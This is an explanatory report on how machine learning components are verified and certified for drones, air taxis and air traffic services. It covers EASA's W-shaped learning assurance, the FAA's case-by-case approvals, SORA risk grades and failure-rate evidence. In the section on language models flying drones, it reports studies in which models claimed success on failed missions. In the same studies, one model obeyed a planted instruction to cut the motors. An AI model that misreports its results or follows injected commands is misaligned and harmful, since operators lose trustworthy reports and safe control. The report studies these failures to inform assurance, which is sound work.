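# Verifying and validating machine learning across drones, air taxis and new air traffic systems

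## Why learned components are hard to check, and what it means for a method to transfer

In machine learning, engineers collect examples and use a training algorithm to find a function that fits them, instead of writing the function themselves. This suits tasks that are hard to put into rules, such as recognising a landing place in a camera picture, and such tasks arise in drones, small electric passenger aircraft and the digital services that manage their traffic. However, aviation authorities approve software largely on the basis of a written record that links each part of a program to a stated purpose, and a trained model comes without such a record. Engineers and regulators have been working out what should replace that record, and whether a solution for one kind of aircraft also works for another.

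### Three settings, three components

A drone flying out of its pilot's sight has nobody on board to watch for other aircraft. One solution is to feed images from a camera to a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic whose numerical settings (the weights) come from training. The network marks any aircraft in the images, and other software steers the drone away from them.

An air taxi is a small passenger aircraft, usually electric and able to take off vertically, meant for short flights in and around cities. Its learned component might photograph the ground during the approach and estimate where the landing pad is. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has worked through a similar component, a visual landing guidance system, with the company Daedalean, and published the case in its March 2024 concept paper on machine learning.

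The third component runs on the ground. Low-altitude drone traffic needs services that share flight plans and keep aircraft apart, known as U-space in Europe and UTM in the United States. A learned component in such a service could predict where each aircraft will be in a few minutes, or propose a change of course when two predicted paths come too close, which controllers call a conflict. It doesn't fly any aircraft, so its errors do harm only through the pilots and machines that act on its output.

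These settings will change while people are checking them. In a 2026 review of urban air mobility, Schuchardt, Andreeva-Mori and colleagues report a consensus that the first air taxis will carry conventional pilots, fly in thin traffic and rely on much of today's air traffic control. Dense networks with remotely piloted aircraft come later, perhaps building on the drone traffic services. A pad detector tested for the early air taxis may well end up being used in these later networks, with no pilot on board to notice a bad estimate.

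### Verification and validation

Verification means showing that a component or system meets its stated requirements. Validation means showing that the requirements, and the system built to them, are right for the intended use. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, draw the same line for learned components: validation asks whether the requirements are correct, complete and suitable, while verification compares the data sets and the trained model with what the requirements specify. (Machine-learning engineers also speak of a "validation set", by which they mean data held back for tuning a model. That is a different use of the word.)

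A component can pass the first check and fail the second. Suppose an air taxi maker requires its pad detector to locate the centre of the pad to within one metre in at least 99 per cent of test pictures. The test set has 30,000 pictures, 300 from each of 100 approaches, so the requirement allows 300 misses. The detector misses 300 and passes, but all the misses come from one approach, on which low sun glared off a wet pad. The aircraft had no usable estimate throughout that approach.

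The testers made no mistake. The requirement counted pictures, but a passenger's safety depends on whole approaches, and more testing against the same requirement would never reveal this mismatch. Someone has to go back to the intended use and ask what happens when the detector misses the pad. They might then add a rule that the detector may never lose the pad for more than two seconds, and verification would start over against the new requirement. The original requirement could also have overlooked lighting. If all 100 approaches took place by day and the operator plans evening flights, the 99 per cent score doesn't show how well the detector works in the dark.

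Gaps like these are easier to miss in learned components. A conventional program's intended behaviour is written in "shall" statements that a reviewer can read, but Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that much of a learned component's intended behaviour emerges from training. The training images partly serve as the specification, so leaving out night scenes is in effect leaving out a requirement.

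### How aviation assures ordinary software

The main standard for airborne software is DO-178C, published in Europe as ED-12C. It requires developers to meet a list of objectives but does not require them to measure the code's failure rate. The list is longer for software whose failure could do more harm.

Engineers start with a safety assessment, in which they work out what happens to the aircraft if a function fails. The worst effect sets the design assurance level of the software behind that function, from A (strictest) to E. Air traffic management has a parallel scale, the software assurance level.

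| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Detailed (low-level) requirements | Code coverage that tests must reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Yes | Statements, decisions, and each condition within a decision |
| B | Hazardous | Yes | Statements and decisions |
| C | Major | Yes | Statements |
| D | Minor | No | None |
| E | No safety effect | No | None |

An assurance level applies to a function on a particular aircraft. According to the *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), level D may be appropriate on a small uncrewed aircraft even for systems whose failure could lead to loss of control. On an airliner, the same failure would call for a level at or near A.

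Once the level is set, developers break the aircraft's requirements down into system requirements, then into high-level and low-level software requirements, and finally into code. According to *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (2023), every line of code traces to a requirement, and every requirement to code. This lets a reviewer check why any line is there.

Tests come next, and testers write them from the requirements, without looking to the code for ideas. While the tests run, a tool records which parts of the code they reach. This is structural coverage. Take a warning that must sound when an aircraft is low and its landing gear is up:

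- One test, low with the gear up, runs every statement, including the one that sounds the warning.
- Decision coverage needs a second test in which the warning stays silent.
- The strictest measure, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), needs evidence that each condition matters by itself. Three tests supply it: low with gear up, low with gear down, and high with gear up.

If some code stays unreached after all the requirements-based tests have run, then a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or somebody wrote code that nobody asked for. Developers measure coverage largely to find this last kind of code, which can add behaviour outside the specification.

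### Where a neural network breaks the chain

A designer can write the requirement "find the pad's centre within one metre", but cannot derive from it that a certain weight should be 0.37. The training algorithm sets all the weights together, and reading them reveals almost nothing about what the network will do. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, regard it as practically impossible to map weights to the functions they carry out, and conclude that a learned model cannot meet the standard's traceability objectives. The FAA takes the same view. Engineers can still use conventional methods to trace the code to the network, by showing that the program computes what the trained network prescribes, but they cannot trace the network to the requirement.

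Classifying a neural network's weights as data instead of code does not remove the verification problem. DO-178C's category for such data, the parameter data item, covers things like configuration tables, but it requires the developer to verify all behaviour that results from the file's contents. Dmitriev and colleagues consider this practical for a small table but impossible for a large network.

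Structural coverage fails differently, because it becomes too easy to achieve. The code of a typical network multiplies numbers by weights, adds them up, applies a simple function and repeats this for the next layer. It has hardly any branches, so a picture of a landing pad, a picture of a car park and a black frame all run through the same lines. Dmitriev and colleagues cite earlier work in which one randomly picked input covered 100 per cent of the code. Bezzecchi and colleagues make a similar point about neurons, the network's small computing units: every input exercises all of them to some degree. The pad detector and the same program filled with random weights could both reach full coverage with one test, because coverage doesn't measure the values of the weights, where the important differences lie.

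Learned components also make failure analysis harder. Engineers normally list how each part can fail and trace the effects up to the whole aircraft. The FAA warns that a learned component's anomalous behaviour may not be identifiable in advance, which would leave the list incomplete by an unknown amount.

This does not rule out the whole scale, because Dmitriev and colleagues found a way to meet the standard at level D. Engineers train the network as part of system design and hand the finished model to the software team, which treats it as the low-level requirements. Level D sets no objectives for low-level requirements, so the missing trace breaks no rule, and the team tests the written high-level requirements in the usual way. The argument is a fair reading of the standard, but it works only because the standard requires less at level D, and the network is no easier to inspect. The objectives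 for low-level requirements apply from level C upward.

Collins Aerospace has taken a network through approval at that lowest working level. Its Recommended Cruise Level function uses a compact neural network to suggest efficient altitudes to pilots, who can ignore the suggestions. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works at Collins, report that the FAA and the company agreed on what evidence would satisfy the regulations, and that the network needed no less evidence for being a small part of a larger system. The FAA and Collins chose this function as a trial because a slightly inefficient cruising altitude endangers nobody, which makes it an easier case than a pad detector that guides an aircraft to the ground.

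The industry has known about the gap since at least 2020. In *AFE 87*, a report for a project that included Airbus, Boeing, the FAA and NASA, Redman, Ward and Carrico (2020) wrote that existing processes need explicitly specified behaviour and traceability down to the source code, and that research on the safety assurance of machine learning was scarce. In a paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA (2026) still lists the difficulty of describing learned behaviour through a flow-down of requirements, along with sensitivity to changes in operating context. EASA's response, learning assurance, shifts much of the scrutiny to the data and the training. The joint industry standard on the subject, ED-324, is still a draft. EUROCAE, the European standards body, gives a target publication date of 31 December 2026 on its *WG 114* page.

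### Frozen models and models that keep learning

The discussion so far has assumed a frozen model, whose training ends before the component enters service, so the weights on the aircraft are the ones the developer tested. The FAA calls this "learned" AI and EASA calls it offline learning. Other models keep adjusting their weights in flight or in daily operation, which the FAA calls "learning" AI and EASA calls online learning.

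What has to be checked depends on whether the model is frozen or keeps learning in service. The developer of a frozen model may record data in service and train a better version, but that version needs its own safety assurance before anyone installs it, so the cost of assurance limits how often the model can be updated. A model that keeps learning changes continually, so no one can qualify each version. The assurance would have to cover the learning itself, including the chance that the model learns something false and gets worse. The FAA treats this as a research topic and suggests that it may need new regulations, such as recurrent certification. Redman and colleagues expected the first commercial uses to be frozen, and Dmitriev and colleagues confine their analysis to frozen networks.

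How a developer trains a model is a separate matter. Reinforcement learning improves a model by trial and error, rewarding good outcomes, and is a natural candidate for a traffic service that must learn to resolve conflicts. The developer can run all the trials in a simulator and then freeze the model. EASA's 2024 guidance left reinforcement learning for later, and EASA (2026) addresses it in the draft successor, released for comment in June.

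The FAA describes learned AI as fixed and deterministic, and Bezzecchi and colleagues insist that its outputs are neither random nor unpredictable. A landing-pad detector with frozen weights should return the same estimate each time it is given the same picture on the same properly controlled computer. EUROCAE's page is therefore misleading about frozen systems when it ascribes "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities" to AI. But nobody knows how the detector will perform on pictures that haven't been tested, and the pads, weather and traffic can still change after the weights are frozen. The FAA accordingly expects developers to consider the whole range of conditions over a product's life, and to treat a departure from that range in service as a safety matter.

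### Process, technique and evidence

A method transfers when people can reuse it after the aircraft, the place or the traffic has changed. The word "method" covers several things, so a claim that a method "also works for air taxis" may be true of only some of them.

The process is the series of steps a team follows. For example, *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) sets out steps for describing the conditions in which a learned component must work and applies them to PYCASX, a collision-avoidance system that uses neural networks for compression. A team working on a landing camera could attempt the same steps.

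The technique is the tool or mathematics used to carry out a step. One example is a program that computes proven limits on a network's output. An engineer could run the same program on a different network.

The evidence is what people obtain by applying a technique to one component under stated conditions. For the imagined pad detector, the 30,000 pictures and the 99 per cent score describe the particular weights, camera and approaches tested. Even a new computer on the same aircraft can put that evidence in question. Under EASA's guidance, as Bezzecchi and colleagues summarise it, a change to the hardware or software that runs the model calls for an analysis of which objectives to reassess, and the earlier certification does not carry over automatically.

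## The approval process that all aircraft types are meant to share

EASA's learning assurance relies on a record of how engineers chose the data, ran the training and tested the result, because they cannot trace a network's weights to a requirement. Its steps do not depend on the kind of aircraft, and EASA wrote them for every field it regulates, from airliners and drones to air traffic services. Of everything in this subject, this process is therefore the best candidate for use across all these fields without changes.

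### The W-shaped process, step by step

Engineers often draw conventional development as a V. Requirements run down the left arm to the code, and tests run up the right arm, where each level of testing checks the level opposite it. EASA and Daedalean added a second V for the learning, which makes a W. The diagram appears again in the report on their second joint project (EASA, 2021). The first V ends with a trained model that has passed its tests on the developer's computers. In the second V, developers convert that model into a form that can run on an aircraft and test it again.

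| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | System requirements, safety assessment, intended operating conditions | Requirements for the component and for its data |
| Data management | Data requirements, raw recordings | Separate training, validation and test sets |
| Training | Training and validation sets, chosen type of model, performance measures | A trained model and a record of how the team made it |
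| Verification of the trained model | Trained model, test set | Measured performance, and a limit on how much worse it may be on new data |
| Conversion | Trained model, limits of the onboard computer | The flight model, which EASA calls the inference model |
| Verification of the flight model | Flight model on its real hardware, earlier test results | Evidence that the conversion preserved the performance |
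| Independent checks | Data sets, training and test records | Confirmation, or errors that send the team back |

For the landing-pad detector, the company seeking approval first writes a plan for how it will carry out every step. It then sets requirements for the detector's accuracy, its connections to other equipment, its security and the data it must record in flight. EASA expects a second set of requirements for the pictures, covering their resolution, their origin, how precisely people must mark the pad and whether the pictures are recent enough for the planned use. Specialists in the landing system and in machine learning review the requirements, which then govern the work on the data.

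Some requirements emerge only later, from engineering choices. For example, if the team shrinks its images to speed up training, a distant landing pad may become too small to detect, so the detector will work only within a certain distance of the pad. EASA calls these additions derived requirements. The team has to report each one to the people doing the safety assessment, because the choice behind it may have changed what can happen to the aircraft.

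During data management, the team collects, labels and cleans the pictures and divides them into three sets. Engineers use the training set to determine the model's weights and the validation set to choose between versions of the model, and they leave the test set untouched until verification. Neighbouring frames of a video look almost the same, so if frames from one approach are in both the training set and the test set, the test partly measures what the model has memorised. EASA wants strict separation for the more critical components and would tolerate some overlap for the least critical.

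Before training, the engineers set the performance measures and record their software and settings. A company that relies on its training software to produce a safe model has to qualify that software first. EASA prefers companies to rely on tests of the finished model instead, as Bezzecchi and colleagues explain. EASA asks for those tests to produce both a score on the test set and an upper limit on how far performance could drop on unseen data. Its research project MLEAP has looked for practical ways to calculate that limit.

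A training computer may store each weight to many decimal places, while the onboard computer has room for only a few. Engineers then convert the model by rounding the weights and rewriting the network for the smaller machine. Rounding could shift the estimated centre of the pad by a few centimetres, or occasionally make the model miss the pad altogether. EASA therefore expects the team to document every such change and show that it does not degrade the model's behaviour.

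DO-178C applies to the resulting code as usual, but compliance does not show that the flight model still behaves like the trained one. Code can match its own specification perfectly and still differ from the network that passed the earlier tests. Bezzecchi and colleagues write that, under the draft industry standard, the team has to compare the two models after building the flight model into the wider software or system.

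People who did not do the original work also check the data and the learning process. They might find that the same landing approach was put in two data sets by mistake. The team then tests the whole component and the landing system, each against its own requirements.

A reviewer can use these records to find out why a picture is in the training set, but not why a weight has its value, so tests have to supply the missing evidence. EASA does not specify which tests to use. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* notes that no regulatory guidelines exist on the tools and methods for meeting several of the objectives. Two companies could therefore follow all the steps and present quite different evidence.

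### Where the European rules stand

These steps come from Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper, published in March 2024, and are not yet binding. For now, EASA applies its concept papers to real projects through special conditions, which are requirements written for one design to fill a gap in the existing rules.

Issue 02 covers EASA's first two levels of AI. At Level 1, the system assists a person who makes the decisions. At Level 2, it can act by itself while a person oversees it and can override it. Level 3, which Issue 02 left for later, covers systems that operate with little or no real-time human intervention.

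The first formal proposal, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, followed on 10 November 2025. EASA drafted it to bring aviation into line with the requirements for high-risk systems in the European Union's AI Act. It sets general specifications for AI assurance, human factors and ethics at Levels 1 and 2, and covers supervised learning (from examples that come with the right answer) and unsupervised learning (from examples without one), according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had yet to respond to them in September, according to Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026).

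A second proposal, which EASA planned for 2026, is supposed to write these general specifications into the rules of each aviation domain. It had not appeared when Ryan wrote. EASA's list of affected regulations includes those for air taxis, air traffic services, U-space, aerodromes and the licensing of pilots and controllers. Until the second proposal appears, air taxi makers and U-space providers can read the same general specifications but can't look up exactly what their own regulations will require.

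EASA widened the guidance again in Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, which it released on 3 June 2026 and opened for comment until 12 August. Besides reinforcement learning, the draft adds symbolic AI (systems that reason from an explicit store of facts and rules) and Level 3. EASA intends Level 3 for operations in which the responsible person is remote or absent, so it would suit a drone fleet better than anything in Issue 02.

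EUROCAE and SAE International, an engineering standards body, are writing the industry standard jointly, so it has two names, ED-324 and ARP6983. Their *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA in August of that year, gave June 2026 as the publication date. The committee was then working through about 1,800 comments from a first SAE ballot and had planned a second ballot for March 2026. The target publication date has since moved to 31 December 2026.

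The first edition will apply to aircraft with and without crews and to air traffic management, but it covers only frozen models trained by supervised learning, up to design assurance level C. That limit would allow the pad detector only if its failure could cause nothing worse than a major effect. EUROCAE doesn't expect to publish its supporting report and worked use cases until 30 June 2027, so teams would have the standard for six months without official examples of how to apply it.

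These delays affect the rules as well. A regulation sets what a company must achieve, and a standard gives it an accepted way to do so. EASA has worried that ED-324 may arrive too late to support its rulemaking. Without the standard, a company can still propose its own methods, but it must justify them for each project.

### The FAA's case-by-case route

The American approach starts with those individual arguments. The FAA began examining learned components around 2021 or 2022, held technical meetings with industry, and drew on those meetings for its 2024 roadmap. As Bezzecchi and colleagues describe it, the FAA keeps the existing certification process wherever it works, adds new methods only where it clearly does not, and expects industry standards to follow from experience. It wants to gain that experience where failures do less harm, such as in advisory functions, experimental aircraft,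 drones and cargo flights.

Collins Aerospace's Recommended Cruise Level function, the level D network that suggests altitudes to pilots, is an example of this route. It replaces a computationally intensive calculation. To get it approved, the company used an Issue Paper, a document in which the FAA and an applicant record how a novel design will satisfy regulations that were not written for it.

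Collins began the process with a white paper explaining the network's design, its intended use and the conditions in which it should work. The paper also described where the training data came from, how Collins had selected them, and the training procedure, tools and settings. It included test results showing that the trained network met its requirements for accuracy and reliability. The FAA assessed all this within its existing framework and agreed with Collins on a means of compliance, which is an accepted way of showing that a design meets the rules. They recorded it in an approved Issue Paper that applies to several Technical Standard Orders, the FAA's minimum performance standards for types of equipment.

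That white paper covers requirements, data, training and verification, much like the W. Collins and the FAA settled what was enough for one function, while EASA is trying to settle it for all functions in advance. Another company could organise its submission in the same way, but it could not reuse Collins's test results and might not be able to reuse the kind of test. The older, slower calculation can presumably supply the right altitude for any number of test cases. A pad detector has no such calculation to check against, so somebody has to establish where the pad is in every test picture.

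The FAA also has a substantive objection to ED-324, which is that the draft concentrates on how people develop a model and too little on the model they end up with. It has told industry that it will expect requirements, and evidence, on six properties:

- how closely the outputs match the expected ones
- how the model behaves inside and outside its intended conditions
- how large an error to expect in use
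- how much statistical confidence the outputs deserve
- how much an output changes when the input changes slightly
- whether the data cover all valid inputs

The objection is reasonable, because two teams could follow the W-shaped process with equal care and produce detectors of very different quality. But the European process also requires performance tests and limits how much performance can drop on new data, and SAE International and EUROCAE call their own draft "performance-based". The two sides want much of the same evidence. They disagree about how much a well-run process should count when evidence from the finished model is limited.

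### Components trained by trial and error

In the W-shaped process, a team assembles its data, inspects them and then trains on them. Reinforcement learning doesn't work in that order. In Assurance Platform's *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control*, a teaching case, a small network with about 8,320 adjustable numbers recommends instructions for aircraft, and a human controller issues, changes or rejects them. The network learned by directing simulated traffic, not from a set of traffic situations labelled with the right instruction.

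The training data are created during training. Turning an aircraft left leads to a different situation from turning it right, and as the network improves, it meets different situations from those it met early in training. A reviewer therefore cannot approve the training set in advance, but can examine the simulator, the starting situations and the reward, which is the score the network is trained to maximise. A mistake in the reward is as serious as mislabelling every picture in a training set. If the score depends only on keeping aircraft apart, the network may learn to send them all on very long detours.

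Much of the W still applies to reinforcement learning. The team still needs requirements, can hold back starting situations for a final test, and has to convert the finished network and test it again, as with any other network. The data management step and the independent check on it need rewriting. One attempt is *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025), which adapts AMLAS, an existing method for building safety arguments about machine learning, into a repeating cycle. The paper demonstrates this on a wheeled vehicle that has to reach a target without hitting anything, so aviation could borrow the procedure, but the paper provides no evidence about flying.

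EASA seems to be moving the same way. According to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the opening chapters of Proposed Issue 03, the first half of the W-shaped process now covers the management of scenarios and stored knowledge as well as data. ED-324 leaves reinforcement learning to its second edition, and EUROCAE's gap analysis is due in June 2027.

### Language models that somebody else trained

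Large language models cause a deeper problem. A drone company that rents one from an AI provider did not choose the training data, cannot inspect them and has no control over the training. *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control* (Ramos Silva and Burke, 2026) points out that the W-shaped process assumes the developer controls the training. It also reports that EASA's draft Issue 03 treats such a model as an off-the-shelf component. The draft allows the model only up to level D and does not let it contribute to any hazard worse than a slight degradation.

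Ramos Silva and Burke's own experiment suggests why EASA is so strict. They connected language models to ArduPilot and PX4, two widely used open-source autopilots. The model receives a mission as a paragraph of plain English and flies it by calling functions such as "take off". A server checks every call against limits on altitude, speed and position, and the autopilot keeps the aircraft stable. Eleven models (counting one twice, with its reasoning mode on and off) flew eight missions in simulation, five times on each autopilot. Smaller campaigns brought the total to 1,037 scored trials, including 27 with real quadcopters in netted cages. The researchers scored the trials from flight records and disregarded the models' own reports.

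On six routine missions, eight of the eleven models passed at least 90 per cent of their trials on ArduPilot, and seven did on PX4. But one mission required a hover of about ten seconds, and the original scoring ignored how long the hover lasted. When the scoring included duration, only one model reached 90 per cent on ArduPilot and three did on PX4. A language model has no clock and can let time pass only by making another call. The models also reported 62 of the 124 failed trials as successes.

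Two further missions tested safety. In one, the researchers told the model to fly to a point 50 kilometres away, outside the permitted zone. The models declined in 48 of 110 trials, the server blocked the other 62, and no aircraft left the zone. In the other, the researchers planted an instruction to cut the motors. The server answered dangerous requests with a warning and a one-time code, which the model had to send back to confirm. Grok 4.20 refused every time with its reasoning switched on, but with reasoning switched off it sent back the code and cut the motors in all ten trials, each time with the aircraft on the ground.

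Changing one setting reversed the model's behaviour, so a provider's routine update could plausibly do the same. Test results for a rented model may therefore become invalid even if the drone company changes nothing. The zone check is ordinary code that does not depend on which model sends the command, and it blocked every forbidden flight that any of the models ordered, so evidence about the check can still apply after a change of model. That evidence is limited, because the boundary is two-dimensional, nobody has proved that the check works for all inputs, and Ramos Silva and Burke wrote all the tests themselves. They conclude that no safety claim for an operational system could rest on the language model.

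The pass rates also somewhat overstate the models' performance, because the researchers repaired faults in their server partway through and re-flew failed trials but kept every pass. A simple script passed all eight missions on ArduPilot, so it is the better choice for tasks that are known in advance. The models were useful for tasks like finding the nearest hospital on a map service, flying there and coming back, which they managed in 37 of 51 trials.

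*AeroEval* (Astu, Rabha and Simmhan, 2026) uses a language model to write a complete program before takeoff, not to control the drone in flight, so people or tools can examine the program first. Conventional tools check the program's grammar and confirm that the functions it calls exist, and a language model compares it with the user's request. A program that passes runs in a simulator. For simple navigation, a calculation compares the flown path with the correct one, with a tolerance of two metres at each waypoint. For missions with many acceptable paths, such as surveying a farm, a language model reads the recorded path and a description of the surroundings and judges whether the drone did its job. If the program fails at any stage, the model that wrote it receives a diagnosis and tries again.

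With this checking, an existing program generator completed 19 of 20 navigation tasks instead of 11. On five kinds of more complex mission, each run ten times, successes rose from 17 to 44 out of 50 runs. Both stages contributed. In a separate comparison with fewer retries, the success rate was 44 per cent when only the program was checked, 56 per cent when only the flight was checked, and 88 per cent with both. Of 293 programs for the complex missions, 151 passed the checks on the text, but 103 of those then failed in simulation or when the flight was judged, some by flying straight into a building.

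The language model performed less well as a judge, accepting three of the 12 recorded flights that experts had rejected from a set of 15. In the study, a run counted as successful when both stages accepted the program, so a wrong acceptance also counted as a success, and the figure of 44 out of 50 may be too high. In the default setup, o3-mini both wrote and judged the programs, so it could repeat its own mistakes. Three missions worked on a small real drone, with one flight each, after an expert had reviewed the programs.

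AeroEval nevertheless suggests a way around the missing training records. EASA proposed in September 2026 that a tool used by an approved organisation may need no qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its output. A language model that writes programs could in principle be exempt on this basis, because its output is code and aviation has established ways to check code. AeroEval's checks are neither full nor independent enough, so a company would have to replace the language-model judge with calculations or human review. That might remove much of the convenience of generating programs on demand. If a model commands the drone live, there is no time for such a review.

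### One framework or one for each domain

NPA 2025-07 sets general requirements that do not depend on the technology or start from each sector's existing rules, as Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* explains. A supplier who sells one camera system to a drone maker and an air taxi maker could therefore keep one set of procedures, and regulators could train their reviewers once. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for manufacturers, fear that if authorities fail to agree on a common process, companies will have to certify everything twice, at a cost that would probably keep the technology out of aircraft. EASA will recognise ED-324 only if it continues to cover both aircraft and air traffic management.

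The argument for separate rules is that general requirements mean little until they are applied to a specific use. EASA asks for representative data. For a landing pad detector, that means different sun angles, weather and pad markings. For a traffic predictor, it means different densities and mixtures of aircraft, and knowing how to choose the first kind of data is little help with the second. Human roles also differ. A pilot has time to reject a bad altitude, whereas one person supervising twenty drones may not notice a bad command. Approval differs too, because authorities normally approve a small drone for a particular operation, based on a risk assessment, but certify a passenger aircraft as a type. EASA accepts some of this. It wants each domain to have its own test for when a tool needs qualification, and it told Asian and Pacific regulators that its framework was not a model to copy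 unchanged.

The general process fits frozen, supervised components well enough in all three settings, provided that domain rules supply the thresholds, the data criteria and the human role. Where it fits badly, the training method is the cause, not the type of aircraft. A traffic service and a drone controller trained by reinforcement learning both lack a fixed data set, and a rented language model has unknown training data whether it commands a quadcopter or advises a control tower. Separate rules for drones, air taxis and traffic services would solve neither problem. Both need assurance steps that vary with the training method. Proposed Issue 03 begins to provide these steps, but the first edition of ED-324 does not.

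## How much evidence each kind of flight demands

A team that follows the W-shaped process still has to know how good its component must be. Regulators set that standard by the harm a failure could do, using different methods for drones, air taxis and air traffic services. A small fleet can fly enough hours in months to show that the standard is met for some drone flights, but no fleet could do so in centuries for an air taxi full of passengers.

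### Drones: a grade for each operation

In Europe, a drone operation beyond the simplest, lowest-risk kind usually needs its own authorisation. The operator makes the case for it using the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), a ten-step method from JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities. The current version, SORA 2.5, is in EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025). EASA's *ED Decision 2025/018/R* (2025) adopted version 2.5 and left version 2.0 in force. National regulators can be stricter. Finland's has accepted only version 2.5 for new applications since 31 March 2026, according to Traficom's *EASA has published the SORA 2.5 risk assessment methodology*.

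SORA's safety targets aim to ensure that drones pose no more risk to people uninvolved in the flight than crewed aviation does. Drones should cause fewer than one death on the ground per million flight hours. They should collide with crewed aircraft less than once per 10 million flight hours where pilots mostly avoid each other by sight, and less than once per billion where controllers keep traffic apart.

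Operators don't have to demonstrate these rates directly. They look up a ground risk class from the drone's size, its top speed and the population density in the most crowded part of the area. A parachute, or buildings that shelter people, can lower the class. Operators then find an air risk class, from a (almost no crewed aircraft) to d (many). Together, the two classes determine the specific assurance and integrity level (SAIL), a grade from I to VI. The higher the grade, the less often the operator is allowed to lose control of the drone.

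Take a drone two metres across with a top speed of 30 metres per second, in air risk class b, with nothing to lower its ground risk:

| Where it flies | People per km² | Ground risk class | SAIL | Evidence about the design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest, large farms | Under 5 | 3 | II | Designer's statement |
| Small farms | Under 50 | 4 | III | Designer's statement |
| Homes on large plots | Under 500 | 5 | IV | EASA design verification report |
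| Suburb | Under 5,000 | 6 | V | EASA type certificate |
| City centre | Under 50,000 | 7 | VI | EASA type certificate |
| Large crowd | Over 50,000 | 8 | None | Outside SORA |

The drone is the same in every row, but each row allows about ten times as many people under the drone as the row above, so losing control becomes about ten times as dangerous. A learned component that needs only its designer's assurance over farmland needs full certification over a suburb. In air risk class d, the grade is always VI, even over empty ground.

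EASA also rates how well a safety measure works separately from how strong the evidence for it is, and credits the operator with only the lower rating. A neural network that works very well but has little evidence to show it therefore counts as a weak safety measure. At grade II, operators normally don't have to show the authority that the design is safe and reliable. But EASA refers them to extra guidance if the design has novel or complex features with very little operating experience, and many learned components fit that description.

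A drone flying at a low grade is allowed to lose control more often, so people in neighbouring areas may need extra protection. If the drone in the table flies at grade II within a kilometre of a crowd of 40,000 or more, the operator needs a highly robust means of keeping it inside its area, and EASA has to verify that part of the design. This favours using a simple boundary function, backed by the strongest evidence, and requiring less evidence for the network.

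SORA does not apply to flights that carry people. It also leaves collisions between two drones to a future revision, so it does not yet set a target for the main risk that a drone traffic service is supposed to reduce.

### The American rule for flights beyond sight

The FAA has mostly approved flights beyond the pilot's sight case by case. Its planned rule, Part 108, would replace this approach with general conditions for such flights. The FAA proposed the rule on 7 August 2025 and has until 7 December 2026 to issue the final version. Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that White House reviewers received the text in July and still had it on 3 December.

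Under the proposal, pilots whose aircraft do not broadcast their position would in some circumstances have to give way to drones. The exceptions include aircraft arriving at or leaving airports, busier controlled airspace and the most densely populated areas. A drone most needs a learned camera detector to spot aircraft that do not broadcast. Because the rule would give the pilots of those aircraft part of the duty to avoid a collision, a regulator might accept weaker evidence for the detector. But the rule would not improve the detector, and a pilot may not see a small drone in time. The FAA reopened comments on these provisions in January 2026, and the US Government Accountability Office has since found gaps in the agency's planning for collision avoidance between crewed and uncrewed aircraft.

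### Air taxis: a target for each failure

EASA certifies air taxis under a special condition for small aircraft that take off vertically. The condition has two categories, basic and enhanced. After a critical failure, a basic aircraft must be able to make a controlled emergency landing, while an enhanced one must be able to fly on and land safely at a suitable site. EASA requires the enhanced category for aircraft that carry paying passengers or fly over congested areas.

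The targets apply to failures of the aircraft's systems, not to deaths on the ground. For the enhanced category, EASA's means of compliance allow no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, the same limit as for airliners, and no single failure may cause one. In the basic category, the targets are looser for aircraft with fewer passenger seats, and the smallest are allowed one catastrophic failure per 10 million flight hours.

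Bezzecchi and colleagues quote EASA's starting position, which is to accept no learned components at design assurance levels A and B, the two most critical. A pad detector whose error could crash the aircraft would be at level A, so EASA would reject it however well it scored in tests. A company using one would have to design the landing system so that a detector error would have a major effect at worst, for example by giving the pilot an independent source of position.

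The exclusion is sensible while there is no accepted way to produce the evidence. It affects air taxis much more than drones because assurance levels depend on the aircraft, so a network could be acceptable on a small drone while a similar one is barred from an air taxi.

### Air traffic services: at least as safe as before

EU law sets no single failure rate for changes to air traffic systems. A provider that wants to give its controllers a machine learning tool that predicts conflicts between aircraft has to identify the hazards, choose safety criteria for that change and show that the service will meet them. The criteria may be risk figures or measurable proxies for risk, such as how often aircraft come closer than the rules allow. The provider must normally choose criteria that, if met, indicate the service will be at least as safe as before. A company that supplies only data or software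 only has to show that its product behaves as specified under stated conditions.

Comparing safety with past operations works well for an established control centre, which has years of records. A new drone traffic service has no such records, so its provider has to argue for an absolute level of safety or use a baseline from airspace with different traffic. Either choice needs its own justification.

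### What failure-free hours can show

The simplest evidence for a low failure rate is a long period without failures. If failures happen independently and at a constant rate, the probability of seeing none in *n* hours is e^(−rate × *n*), which falls to 5 per cent when rate × *n* is about 3. So after *n* hours without a failure, an engineer can say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below about 3/*n*.

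Demonstrating a rate of one failure in a million hours takes 3 million hours without a failure. A thousand drones flying 1,000 hours a year each would log those hours in three years. For one failure in a billion hours, the same fleet would need 3 billion hours, or 3,000 years. In either case, a single failure raises the required hours by more than half. The hours also have to come from the same version of the component, in conditions like those in which it will be used.

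Drones need less evidence over sparsely populated areas because SORA's ground target counts deaths, and most crashes there kill nobody. If one loss of control in 1,000 is fatal, the operator can lose control once per 1,000 hours and still meet the target, and 3,000 hours without a loss of control are enough to show this. Where the population is ten times denser, it takes about 30,000 hours. This reduction doesn't apply to air taxis, because the people at risk are on board.

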